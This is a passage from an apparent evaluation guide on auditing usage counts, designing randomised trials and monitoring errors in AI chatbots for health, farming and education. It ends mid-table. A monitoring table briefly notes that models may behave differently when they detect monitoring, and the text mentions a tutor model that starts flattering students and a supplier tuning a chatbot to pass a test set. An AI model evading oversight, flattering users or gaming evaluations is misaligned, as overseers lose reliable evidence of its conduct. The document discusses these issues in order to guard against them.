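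Recent users complicate retention rates because they have not yet had time to stay or leave. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a health system that gave staff an AI tool for searching patient records. A month after starting, 450 of 753 users (60 percent) were still using it. The researchers excluded people who started in July from this calculation because the August data were incomplete. Dividing by all 2,475 users in the study would have given a misleading 18 percent. Retention also ranged from 40 to 81 percent depending on the month in which people started, which a single average would have hidden.

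The auditor also splits the counts by group, such as sex, district, language and type of phone. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) found that WhatsApp suited younger and more digitally confident farmers, while telephone lines were essential for reaching women and older people. Babyl, a telephone health service in Rwanda, at first required patients to have a phone registered in their own name. In April 2021 it began letting them register from a shared phone, and registrations by women then rose 64 percent, according to its parent company, Babylon (2021). Splitting the counts by sex might have revealed the problem sooner. The district office's monthly records list each woman's clinic but not her language or type of phone, so the supplier would have to add both.

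Finally, someone other than the supplier recomputes the totals from the raw log entries. Suppliers benefit from high counts and often have close ties to the people who report them. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, 2026) lists how many messages each of 14 teachers in Cameroon sent during training through a WhatsApp chatbot. The paper discloses that one of its authors advises the startup that worked on the deployment, but readers still have to trust the counts. Since raw logs can also be wrong, an auditor should compare them with something the supplier does not control, such as the phone company's bill for text messages, and call a random sample of users to check that they exist.

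### How the same result reads in a press release

The district chatbot costs $600,000, and the cost per woman depends on which women the office counts.

| Women counted | Number | Cost per woman | Possible press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the chatbot | 100,000 | $6 | "AI service reaches 100,000 expectant mothers for just $6 each" |
| Sent at least one message | 20,000 | $30 | "20,000 women turn to AI for pregnancy advice" |
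| Still using it after 30 days | 6,000 | $100 | "AI chatbot wins 6,000 regular users" |

All three numbers are correct. The office had planned for 12,000 retained users (40 percent of 30,000) at $50 each, but each retained user cost $100. A reader who saw only the $6 figure would have no reason to suspect this.

Publicity for real services also blurs these stages. *Agency Fund Accelerator*, an update from one of FarmerChat's funders, reports 1.1 million installs. In Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, Digital Green's communications director says that over a million farmers use FarmerChat. Installing an app is closer to registering than to using it. The Agency Fund update also gives the share of active users who adopted a recommended practice, but not the number of active users, so readers cannot work out how many farmers that is. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025),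 a survey by a research firm working with Digital Green, warns that registrations and downloads do not reflect what farmers experience.

Deployers also measure use in different units. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports 460,000 farmers and extension workers for one service, 350,000 plots of land for another (with "engagement above 60 percent"), and 8.2 million questions resolved for a third. A funder could not rank the three services from these figures.

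### Babyl's two million users, and its 2.8 million

Babyl let Rwandans consult nurses and doctors by phone from 2016 to 2023. Sources for its published usage totals include WIPO (2019), the UN's intellectual property agency; the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020); Babylon's press release about shared phones; The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023); and *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, from the website of Telemedicine ABC, a consultancy whose technical lead worked on Babyl.

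| Date | Users | Consultations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Over 2 million | Over 280,000 | WIPO |
| March 2020 | Over 2 million | Over 1 million | Rwanda Development Board |
| September 2021 | Over 30 percent of adults | Over 2 million | Babylon |
| August 2023 | 2.4 million and "over 2.5 million" in one article | More than 3.5 million | The EastAfrican |
| 2016 to 2023 | 2.8 million | 4.5 million | Telemedicine ABC |

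The user figures appear to count everyone who had ever registered, but some reports treated registration as use. HTN's *Babylon announces 2 million member milestone in Rwanda* reported that 30 percent of the 6.7 million eligible people had registered. Digital Health News' *GP at Hand-like service in Rwanda surpasses 2 million members* covered the same announcement but described the service as "used by more than 2 million people", or around 30 percent of the population, although two million was about 17 percent of Rwanda's 12 million people. Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, wrote both that Babyl had "served" 2.8 million Rwandans and that it had registered more than 2.5 million.

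Only about 14 percent of registered users could have spoken to a clinician, even if each of the 280,000 consultations in WIPO's figures was with a different person. According to *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), about half of the two million had used Babyl to seek care by August 2020. The University of Rwanda's *Updates for Evaluation of Integrated Digital Primary Health Care in Rwanda* (2022) describes the other half as having "dropped" the service, which would mean that they had used it. The difference matters because people who tried Babyl and left may have disliked it, whereas people who registered and never called may not have been ill, or may have signed up only because one of Babyl's 500 local ambassadors encouraged them.

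The user totals are mostly compatible if read as running totals from different dates. *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa* dates the 2.5 million to July 2023, and the 2.4 million may be a slightly older count. The 2.8 million is harder to explain, because Babyl took more than three years to grow from 2 million to 2.5 million and is unlikely to have added another 300,000 in its last few months. The 2.5 million may already have been out of date, though, since it also appeared on Babyl's website as "2,500,000+". Telemedicine ABC equates its 2.8 million with about 30 percent of adults, the same share Babylon had given for 2 million, so either its total or its percentage is probably wrong.

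The consultation totals are less consistent. Babylon reported about 5,000 consultations a day in September 2021. At that rate, six days a week, Babyl would have reached about 5 million by August 2023, more than either published total. Telemedicine ABC's home page, *Simple & affordable telemedicine for low-resource settings*, gives a total of over 2 million and an average of 2,500 a day, but that average would come to about 5.5 million over seven years.

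Different definitions could explain part of the gap. A patient spoke to a triage nurse and then, in many cases, to a doctor or senior nurse, so one illness might count as one consultation or two. *Digital Health in Response to COVID‐19 in Low‐ and Middle‐income Countries* refers to "medically motivated" consultations, which suggests that the total included other kinds. Babyl linked patients' records to their national ID numbers, so an auditor with the raw data could have counted, for each year, the people who had at least one consultation. None of the published totals gives that number.

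### How long people keep using AI services

Some of the best evidence on retention in poorer countries comes from Sierra Leone, where teachers could ask an AI chatbot questions on WhatsApp. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17 months of queries from 469 teachers. About 70 percent were active in the first month after training, falling to roughly 25 percent by the 17th. The median teacher sent about three queries a month, while one in ten sent more than 21. Only the earliest group had access for 17 months, so the 25 percent figure is based on fewer teachers than the 70 percent figure.

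The chatbot's records contained 1,038 users, so a deployer could truthfully have announced more than 1,000. Björkegren and colleagues removed people who were not teachers or head teachers, people outside Sierra Leone, and 233 users without a known training date, some of whom were probably genuine. They also removed 60 people who sent no messages after their training day. Adding those 60 back would lower first-month activity from 70 to about 62 percent.

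Other studies are shorter or smaller. ParentText, a chatbot for parents, runs a 23-day programme. *A Digital Parenting Intervention With Intimate Partner Violence Prevention Content* describes a pilot in which South African women stayed in the programme for 13 days on average but used the chatbot on only three of them. Men stayed for three days. Five of 20 women and one of 20 men completed one of its five relationship topics.

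In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), farmers used a WhatsApp chatbot almost daily during a 15-day trial. The researchers had previously given the same farmers an information dashboard for 15 days, but the farmers had largely stopped using it by the second week. The chatbot trial was too short to show whether farmers would still have used the chatbot after a month. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, a trial of FarmerChat in 317 villages, will measure use over a longer period, but runs until the end of 2027.

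These figures are hard to compare with the district chatbot's 30 percent. Teachers in Sierra Leone had between one and several hours of training, and Björkegren and colleagues counted only those who used the chatbot again after it, while the district office counts every woman who sent at least one message. A fairer comparison would be another maternal-health service that recruits in the same way and counts users over the same period.

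### What a correct count can still get wrong

When people share phones, a service can have more users than its log shows. In Sierra Leone, 40 percent of the teachers who answered a survey question had lent their phone to colleagues so that they could use the chatbot. Sharing can also make retention look higher than it is. If three women each ask one question from the same phone over three months, the log shows one returning user, although none of the women came back.

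Test accounts inflate usage counts. For *The Medium Matters*, Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues (2025) had actors pose as patients and make 1,071 calls through Babyl's live system to measure its quality of care. These calls were a tiny share of Babyl's millions of consultations, but the same number could account for most of the use in a small pilot's first week. Björkegren and colleagues dealt with practice questions by ignoring each teacher's first day.

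Reminders and rewards can also inflate use. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which one group had extra counselling features and a weekly prompt to use them. This group used the chatbot on significantly more days than the group with the basic version, but other measures of use did not differ significantly and use declined overall. Payments could have a stronger effect. If the district office gave women phone credit for their first message, some of the 20,000 would have written only for the credit. The log should record every reminder and payment so that the auditor can count unprompted messages separately.

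One measure of use can also rise while another falls. When South Africa's MomConnect used AI to personalise its survey questions, fewer mothers answered than with a fixed questionnaire, but mothers sent up to 42 percent more messages of their own, according to the Agency Fund. A deployer could report only one of these results.

Heavy use may reflect need rather than benefit. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* found that people returned often to an AI app, and cautioned that this might reflect distress or over-reliance. A woman who sends the district chatbot 40 messages in a week might be getting excellent advice, or might be seriously ill and getting no useful answer.

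Low use can also be a good sign. *Chatbot to Support the Mental Health Needs of Pregnant and Postpartum Women* reports that use of a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers fell over time, but many came back after a gap, perhaps when they needed support. A woman who asks the district chatbot one question in her third month and another in her eighth may have got everything she wanted, but the audit would not count her as retained.

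### Protecting the people in the logs

Usage logs can endanger the people they describe. They may reveal a pregnancy that a woman has not told her family about, or her messages about violence at home. The supplier already holds this information, but an audit gives it to more people. Most of the ways a deployer can reduce this risk make the count less accurate.

The office's monthly copy of the records already uses codes instead of names, which can make the records harder to match with other data. Björkegren and colleagues used coded identifiers and asked teachers for consent, but they could link only 122 of the 166 teachers in their first survey to the chatbot's records. Some women in the district will refuse consent. If 2,000 of the 20,000 users refused and the auditor left them out, activation would appear to be 18 percent instead of 20. The supplier can correct the figure by reporting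 how many women refused, but the auditor still would not know whether those women kept using the chatbot.

The office also stores message text separately, and an auditor who does not see it cannot tell a medical question from a wrong number. The midwives who already read 500 answers a month could estimate how many conversations are not genuine, so nobody else would need to see the text.

Deleting records early limits the damage from a leak, but it can make user retention impossible to measure. Babyl's system wiped the test patients' call histories every two weeks so that clinicians would not recognise them. If a service did this for everyone, nobody could check who was still using it after 30 days. It could instead keep one yes-or-no entry per woman per month, showing whether she used the service, but the auditor could not then recalculate retention over a different period.

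Publishing results for small groups can reveal who is in them. Suppose the district has 40 clinics, three languages and two types of phone, which makes 240 groups. The 6,000 retained users would average 25 per group, and many groups would be much smaller. If the office hid every group with fewer than ten women, it would probably hide minority-language speakers with basic phones, the women the split was meant to make visible. Combining neighbouring clinics would keep these women in the results but give less local detail.

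Auditors can also ask for less data. For its FarmerChat survey, 60 Decibels received the last three questions from each of 7,131 users, up to about 21,400 questions, and interviewed 450 farmers. It could have first chosen whom to call and then requested only those people's questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Limiting the data this way would matter much more for questions about pregnancy than for questions about maize.

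The district office could also have the auditor work on the office's computers and take away only the totals. The count would be just as accurate, but the auditor would have to trust the office not to alter the records. Comparing the records with the phone company's bill would provide some protection against that.

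## Testing whether it helps the people it serves

A usage audit will show the district office how many women write to its chatbot, but the office needs an impact evaluation to find out whether the chatbot gets them to more check-ups.

Even if 45 percent of users attended four antenatal visits, the threshold in the register entry, that would not show that the advice had helped them, because women who sign up for pregnancy advice are probably keener than average to see a midwife.

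### Choosing a comparison group

The most reliable method is to let a computer pick at random which women get the chatbot. With enough women, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that affects attendance, including motivation, which no clinic records. Randomly assigning individuals also requires the fewest people. But it assumes that the groups don't affect each other, and a woman without the chatbot might borrow a friend's phone. This problem was easier to avoid in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026), which tested Medly, an AI tutor for science, in English secondary schools. The researchers assigned pupils individually and blocked the comparison pupils' access to the relevant lessons.

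Where people share a service, evaluators can assign whole clinics or villages, rather than individuals, to receive it or not. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, did this for PROMPTS, a Kenyan text-message service for mothers, because women join it at clinics. Half of 40 health facilities offered it. Facilities in opposite groups were on average 32 kilometres apart, yet 9 percent of women from the comparison facilities still reported getting pregnancy advice by text, compared with 85 percent of women from the facilities that offered PROMPTS. This design needs a larger sample because women at one clinic share the same midwives and roads, so 50 women from one clinic provide less information than 50 women from 50 clinics.

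In a staged roll-out, every clinic eventually gets the service, and a random draw decides which ones start first. Evaluators compare clinics that have started with those still waiting, using data from the same date because attendance may be rising everywhere for other reasons. This costs little if the deployer would have phased the launch anyway, though it needs as many clinics as the previous design. The benefit must also appear before the last clinics start, which for antenatal visits requires a head start of at least six months. Once every clinic has the chatbot, no comparison group remains for measuring longer-term effects.

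The cheapest design is a matched comparison, in which analysts search existing records for non-users who resemble the users in age, income or distance from a clinic. It assumes that no unrecorded difference affects the results, which is a strong assumption when women choose whether to sign up. *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* studied PROMPTS in two informal settlements in Nairobi without random assignment, comparing household surveys from before and after the launch, and enrolled women with those who had not enrolled. But PROMPTS enrols most women at clinics, so those who joined were probably already more likely to seek care. The change over time would also include the effects of a wider health project in the same settlements.

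### What the comparison group gets

If the comparison group gets only its usual care, the test shows whether the chatbot adds anything to what women have now. If the group gets a leaflet, the test shows whether the chatbot is better than cheap printed advice. If it gets a human adviser, the test shows whether the chatbot could do a midwife's job on the phone.

ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers phone some of them to encourage them to continue, but there are too few workers to phone everyone. From April 2022, an AI system called SAHELI chose whom to call. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a seven-week test of an early version with 23,003 women. Compared with women who got no calls from workers, the drop in listening was 32 percent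 smaller when the AI chose whom to call. It was 5 percent smaller when workers called women in rotation, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the rotation group, ARMMAN could not have told whether the AI's choices or the phone calls themselves had made the difference. Even so, the difference between the AI and rotation groups fell just short of statistical significance.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi that compared Google's tutoring model with human tutors among 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils supported by the model later solved 66.2 percent of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils with human tutors alone. This suggests the AI was at least as good as the tutors, but the trial was small, and it does not show how much pupils would have learned from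 a textbook.

The district office compares the chatbot with usual care, because it promised to improve on the current 40 percent. A funder deciding between the chatbot and a leaflet would want the chatbot compared with the leaflet, which is a tougher test.

### How many women the test needs

The office accepts a 5 percent risk of detecting a difference when the chatbot makes none (the significance level). It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent if the rise is real (the power). The number of women needed in each group is:

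n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of women who attend four visits without the chatbot, and p₂ is the share who do so with it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4875
- (0.45 − 0.40)² = 0.0025
- 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,530 women per group

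This assumes that every woman in the chatbot group uses the chatbot. If only 20 percent do, and their attendance rises by five points, average attendance in the group rises by one point, from 40 to 41 percent, and the test needs about 37,800 women per group. At the office's own target of 30,000 users out of 100,000, the expected rise is 1.5 points and the formula gives about 16,800 women per group. If uptake turned out to be 20 percent, a trial of that size would have only a 46 percent chance of detecting the effect.

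Dropping the non-users from the chatbot group would not help, because the office would then be comparing keen women with everyone. The comparison group also contains women who would have ignored the chatbot, and nobody knows which ones they are. Analysts therefore usually keep everyone in the group the draw assigned them to, which is called intention to treat. They can then estimate the effect on users by dividing the difference between the groups by uptake (one point ÷ 20 percent = five points). *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, reports both kinds of estimate. Dividing by uptake increases the uncertainty by the same factor, so it does not reduce the number of women needed.

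Assigning clusters raises the number again, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of women per cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in attendance that comes from differences between clusters. With clusters of 50 and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45.

| Who the draw assigns | Rise to detect | Women per group |
|---|---|---|
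| Individual women, all of whom use the chatbot | 5 points | 1,530 |
| Clusters of 50 women, all of whom use it | 5 points | 5,280 |
| Individual women, 20 percent of whom use it | 1 point | 37,800 |
| Clusters of 50 women, 20 percent of whom use it | 1 point | 130,400 |

The last design is impossible in a district that offers the chatbot to 100,000 women. Even the second needs about 106 clusters per group, and the district has only 40 clinics. Counting more women at each clinic barely helps. With 20 clinics per group and an ICC of 0.05, thousands of women per clinic would provide no more information than 400 independently sampled women per group, enough to detect a rise of about ten points. Many small clusters are better. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, spread 1,680 Nigerian farming households over 240 villages,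 seven in each, which would multiply the required sample size by only 1.3 at the same ICC.

Researchers often guess the intracluster correlation (ICC). Vatsa and colleagues assumed 0.01, which would cut the sample-size factor for clusters of 50 from 3.45 to 1.49. The district office can estimate the ICC from old clinic registers.

The cheapest solution for the office is to assign women after they ask to join. A woman texts a keyword to sign up, and the computer either connects her to the chatbot or tells her she will receive usual care for now. Nearly everyone in the chatbot group will then use it, so 3,060 sign-ups are enough. Roughly 44,400 women will get the offer in the first eight months, and about 8,900 should sign up if uptake is 20 percent. The result would apply only to women who want such a service, but the office made its promise about those women. The office would have to amend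 its register entry, which describes the comparison group as women without an offer.

Borrowed phones would have a limited effect on the test. If one in ten women in the comparison group used the chatbot on a friend's phone and benefited as much as women in the chatbot group, the gap would shrink to 4.5 points and the test would need about 1,890 women per group, compared with 5,280 with clusters.

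The cost depends mainly on how the office measures attendance. It can cheaply look up visits in the clinic registers by antenatal card number. If it had to phone each woman instead, at an invented price of $10 per interview, 3,060 interviews would take about half of the $60,000 evaluation budget. The 75,600 interviews for a test of the offer would cost $756,000, more than the price of the chatbot.

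These numbers are for an average across all women. The Center for Global Development says that even a minimal impact evaluation needs enough people to measure outcomes in the subgroups that matter. To detect a five-point rise among speakers of a minority language, the office would need 1,530 of them in each group.

### What trials of deployed services have found

PROMPTS is the closest real match to the district chatbot. It sends women scheduled messages, and software answers about 86 percent of their questions and passes the rest to staff. Vatsa and colleagues followed 6,139 women and interviewed them by phone late in pregnancy and seven to eight weeks after birth. Women from the PROMPTS facilities scored 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations higher on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of postnatal check-ups. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations would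 move a typical woman from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Vatsa and colleagues found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, arguably the behaviour most likely to save a life.

The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect effects on health, but it is still useful for judging the five-point rise in four-visit attendance that the district office hopes for. Routine care improved by 0.07 standard deviations. The same gain in four-visit attendance would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the office's figure is optimistic.

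Penda Health's trial of AI Consult shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Agweyu and colleagues expected treatment to fail for 2 percent of patients and planned a trial large enough to detect a drop to 1 percent, which is a large effect for a tool that comments on clinicians' notes. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, half the reduction they had planned for. Hospital admissions and deaths matter more but are rarer, and a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in them. The people running the trial decided not to extend it. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a co-author, Bilal Mateen, says about 139,000 patients would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

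Evidence that SAHELI's calls improved women's health habits is weaker than its builders suggest. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 34,453 women into a group from which the AI could choose women to call and a group that got no calls. Months later, interviewers put 23 health questions to about 1,550 of the women. In the first two of three monthly intakes, 30.6 percent of the AI group were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4 percent of the group that got no calls. More women in the AI group also reported a healthy birth weight. The third improvement the paper highlights, in taking iron tablets, was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

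Two of the 23 results were significant, but chance would produce at least that many about a third of the time if the calls had no effect and the questions were unrelated. The third intake showed no significant differences, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to its women already listening more. The comparison was also no longer fully random, because the AI group included only women who had answered the call, about 77 percent of those the AI chose. Women who answer may also be more careful about taking their tablets. Dasgupta and colleagues matched women on the AI's priority score, which may not capture that difference. Their earlier study included the women who never answered and found no conclusive effect.

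Access to AI can also make things worse. In *Directional AI Advice*, patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their care, found talking to their doctors less smooth, and were less inclined to follow medical advice. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) cites evidence that students given generic chatbots or centrally designed tools performed worse. Its own trial, with 7,200 students, found that tools teachers had designed for their own courses improved results in supervised, in-person exams. The effects of AI tutoring therefore vary between tools, and a ministry can't assume that its own tutor will help because another one did.

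The trials of FarmerChat had not reported effects on harvests by late 2026, though *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* will measure yields and income in 600 Kenyan villages. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes a user survey as an "impact study", but the survey had no comparison group, so some of the farmers who applied the advice might have done the same without it. Respondents can also differ from most farmers, as in a survey covered by *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, where 30 percent had a university or similar degree. Older digital services give some reason for hope. According to an opinion article, Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries point to higher yields overall, although text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso had limited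 effects.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

AI suppliers often replace a model within months, so the system tested in a trial may no longer exist by the time the results come out. In the Center for Global Development's *Evaluating AI* (2025), Han Sheng Chia gives the example of a good AI tutor that starts flattering students after a small change. One evaluation might then find that AI improves learning, and the next that AI harms it.

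Fifteen months passed between the announcement of the Penda trial and the journal's acceptance of the paper, and most of that time went on work other than treating and following patients. PATH (2025) announced the trial on 11 March 2025. Clinics enrolled patients for 12 weeks, from April to July, and researchers followed each patient for two weeks. The journal received the paper in December and accepted it in June 2026. A deployer can shorten this process by publishing its results before journal review. In the district, a trial would add no delay, because the office already has to wait for the births before it can decide.

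Evaluators can freeze the system during a trial. Penda's trial kept one release of the model and controlled changes to its instructions. If the supplier has to change something, the Center for Global Development recommends labelling each version and keeping some people without the service throughout. If the district's supplier replaced the model after four of the eight months, the office could still compare the women who joined in each period with that period's comparison group, but each comparison would have only about a 50 percent chance of detecting a five-point rise.

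Harrison and colleagues propose short trials that schools can repeat as the product changes. Their trial of Medly lasted four weeks. Pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for pupils who revised in their usual way, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31 percent of the pupils who took the first test did not take the final one, and more were missing from the comparison group than from the Medly group. Medly paid for the evaluation, and teachers checked the AI-marked tests of their own pupils. Harrison and colleagues reasonably call the result provisional. Similar results from several more schools using later versions would be much stronger evidence than one trial.

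They also point out that a tool's purpose changes more slowly than its software. The district's trial would test whether answering women's questions by text gets them to the clinic, and better-written answers are unlikely to reverse that finding. A new model could still give dangerous advice that the old one never gave, so its answers need checking even if the tool has already been through a trial.

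### Is it unfair to withhold the service?

A pregnant woman who signs up for help and gets none because of a random draw has a reasonable complaint. Offering it later doesn't help much, since she will have given birth by then.

A random draw is a fair way to share a scarce service. ARMMAN could not call every woman, so some would have gone without calls whatever method it used. This argument is weaker for a chatbot, which could answer 1,530 more women at little extra cost. A stronger argument for the draw is that nobody yet knows whether those women would benefit. The patients and students who did worse with AI would have been better off in the comparison group. Women in the comparison group also keep all their usual care, and the office tells them about the draw and asks for their consent before they sign up. Leaving 1,530 women without the chatbot lets the office learn whether to offer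 it to everyone who comes after them.

The objection holds if there is already good evidence that the service helps. In that case, the office should give the service to everyone and test different versions of it, as Chamberlin and colleagues do by comparing AI farming advice with and without information about the risks of buying fertiliser.

### When a smaller test is enough

A full trial wastes money if no result could change the decision. For example, if fewer than 10,000 women use the chatbot, the office will close it whatever a trial finds. A trial can also come too early. Rebecca Sharp, IDinsight's chief executive, says in *Evaluating AI* that her organisation asks partners who request a randomised trial whether they are ready for one.

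Sometimes the likely benefit is too small to detect at a reasonable cost, as with AI Consult. The model costs about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. Other running costs would reduce that saving. But if the tool roughly covers its costs and its advice remains safe, Penda can sensibly keep it without a trial of 139,000 people.

Smaller tests work best for outcomes that change a lot or vary little between people. In the PROMPTS trial, women's scores on questions about danger signs in pregnancy rose by 3.6 points out of 100. Knowledge scores at the start had a standard deviation of 18 points, so detecting a rise of that size takes about 390 women per group. The office could run such a test in a few months, but the PROMPTS results suggest that women may learn the danger signs without becoming more likely to seek care.

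The quality of advice is also quicker to measure than health, but the result can depend on who grades it. In Penda's earlier study, treatment errors were 13 percent lower with the tool when physicians graded the visits, and 22 percent lower when Korom and colleagues had AI models grade them. A deployer that uses AI graders to save money should have clinicians grade some of the same cases.

A pilot can also provide the numbers needed for a larger trial, such as uptake, the ICC and how many people drop out. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a year-long randomised pilot in Kenya that tests the design before the full trial.

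Shrinking the main trial is a mistake. With 200 women per group, the office would have about a 17 percent chance of detecting a real five-point rise in attendance. Most of the time it would find no significant effect, and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had failed. A significant result in the chatbot's favour would require a measured rise of at least 9.7 points, nearly twice the true one, and the office would put that inflated figure in its press release.

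## Monitoring and reporting errors and harm

A trial compares averages, and an average can improve while the chatbot gives a few women dangerous advice. If the district chatbot persuaded 500 more women to attend their check-ups but told one woman with heavy bleeding to wait until morning, the trial would show the rise in attendance but probably miss the dangerous advice. The office therefore has to look for errors for as long as the service runs, and decide beforehand what it will do when it finds one.

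### The six kinds of monitoring, applied to the district chatbot

Rao and colleagues drew their six kinds of monitoring from 87 papers and three workshops with outside experts and federal staff. The table applies each kind to the district chatbot and lists one barrier that practitioners or researchers named.

| Kind | What the office checks | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the medical answers are still correct | Few reliable model answers to compare with, and gradual decline is hard to spot |
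| Operational | Whether replies arrive, and how quickly | Different companies hold different parts of the logs |
| Human factors | Whether women understand the answers and know that software wrote them | People ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users respond |
| Security | Whether an outsider can read women's messages or manipulate the answers | Some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
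| Compliance | Whether consent and data handling follow the law | The rules keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether women's health improves, and whether any group loses out | Few agreed measures of benefit |

Other barriers affect all six. Workshop participants mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff, and suppliers that release features faster than deployers can check them. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each problem is, so a small office can't tell from their list where to start. For a pregnancy chatbot, the medical answers are the obvious place to start. If the service goes down for an afternoon, women can still phone the clinic, but a woman who gets a confident wrong answer may not call.

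### A fixed set of test questions

Before launch, the office writes 200 questions with model answers. It reruns them after every change to the model, its instructions or the medical guidance it uses. The Center for Global Development sets a minimum of 30 to 50 items, with at least one measure of safety and a pass mark that the team chooses in advance. The office needs more to cover all three local languages and the misspelled shorthand of text messages, which could cause errors in its chatbot, as clumsy wording did in New York's.

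It also runs each question ten times because the answers can vary. If the chatbot answers a question unsafely one time in ten, a single run misses the fault 90 percent of the time, and ten runs all miss it 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

Ten runs of 200 questions produce 2,000 answers, too many for midwives to read after every update. Software can compare them with reference answers and flag the doubtful ones. Midwives then read the flagged answers and a sample of the rest to check the software's grading.

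The office should also rerun the set every month, even if the supplier reports no changes, because the supplier may rent its model from another company that updates it. Some questions should stay secret, or the supplier could tune the chatbot to pass them. When midwives find a dangerous answer in real use, the office should add the question to the set, but report the score on the original 200 separately to compare results over time.

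The test is good for detecting updates that break something that used to work, but a perfect score does not show how often the chatbot goes wrong in ordinary use.

### Reading a random sample of real conversations

To estimate the error rate in ordinary use, someone with medical knowledge has to read a random sample of real conversations. Suppose the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a month, each with one question and one answer. Midwives read 300 of them and find no harmful answer.

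If 1 percent of all conversations were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Finding none therefore makes a rate above 1 percent unlikely, but the true rate could still be close to 1 percent, which would mean 100 harmful answers a month.

When a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, which statisticians call the "rule of three". The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the rate p, where n is the sample size, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small. The table uses the same 5 percent standard for other results.

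| Answers read | Harmful answers found | Highest plausible rate | Harmful answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0 percent | 100 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.6 percent | 60 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.1 percent | 210 |
| 3,000 (six months of 500) | 0 | 0.1 percent | 10 |

The third row matters for the district office, whose rule is to pause the chatbot if more than five of 500 answers are unsafe. If exactly five are unsafe, the chatbot keeps running, although it could be giving 200 unsafe answers a month. A stricter rule would cause more false alarms. The last row holds only if the chatbot did not change during the six months, because samples from an old model are much less informative about a new one.

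A random sample is also a poor way to find errors in rare but dangerous situations. Suppose 200 conversations a month mention a danger sign, such as bleeding or a severe headache, and the chatbot mishandles 20 of them. A random sample of 500 would include one of those 20 on average, and none in about 36 percent of months. The midwives should read all 200 in addition to the random sample. At two minutes each, the 700 answers would take about 23 hours a month.

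The office has to keep the two counts separate, because danger-sign conversations are harder than average and including them would inflate the overall error rate. The office finds these conversations by searching for certain words, so it will miss women who describe their symptoms in unusual ways. The random sample provides some check on how many it misses.

### What Utah's acne pilot can detect

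Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. Under one such agreement, an app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne without an office visit. It cannot treat severe acne or prescribe oral medicines, and it chooses from treatments that humans approved in advance.

Physicians check the app less closely as the pilot goes on, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which covers 500, the app prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards, daily. In the third, physicians review a sample weekly. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

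The table gives the chance that reviewers will see a given kind of error at least once, assuming that each patient has one prescription and that reviewers recognise every error. The figures for the third stage also assume that physicians read a tenth of 1,000 prescriptions a month.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Error in 1 of 20 | Error in 1 of 100 | Error in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
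| 1. Approval beforehand | 100 | 99 percent | 63 percent | 10 percent |
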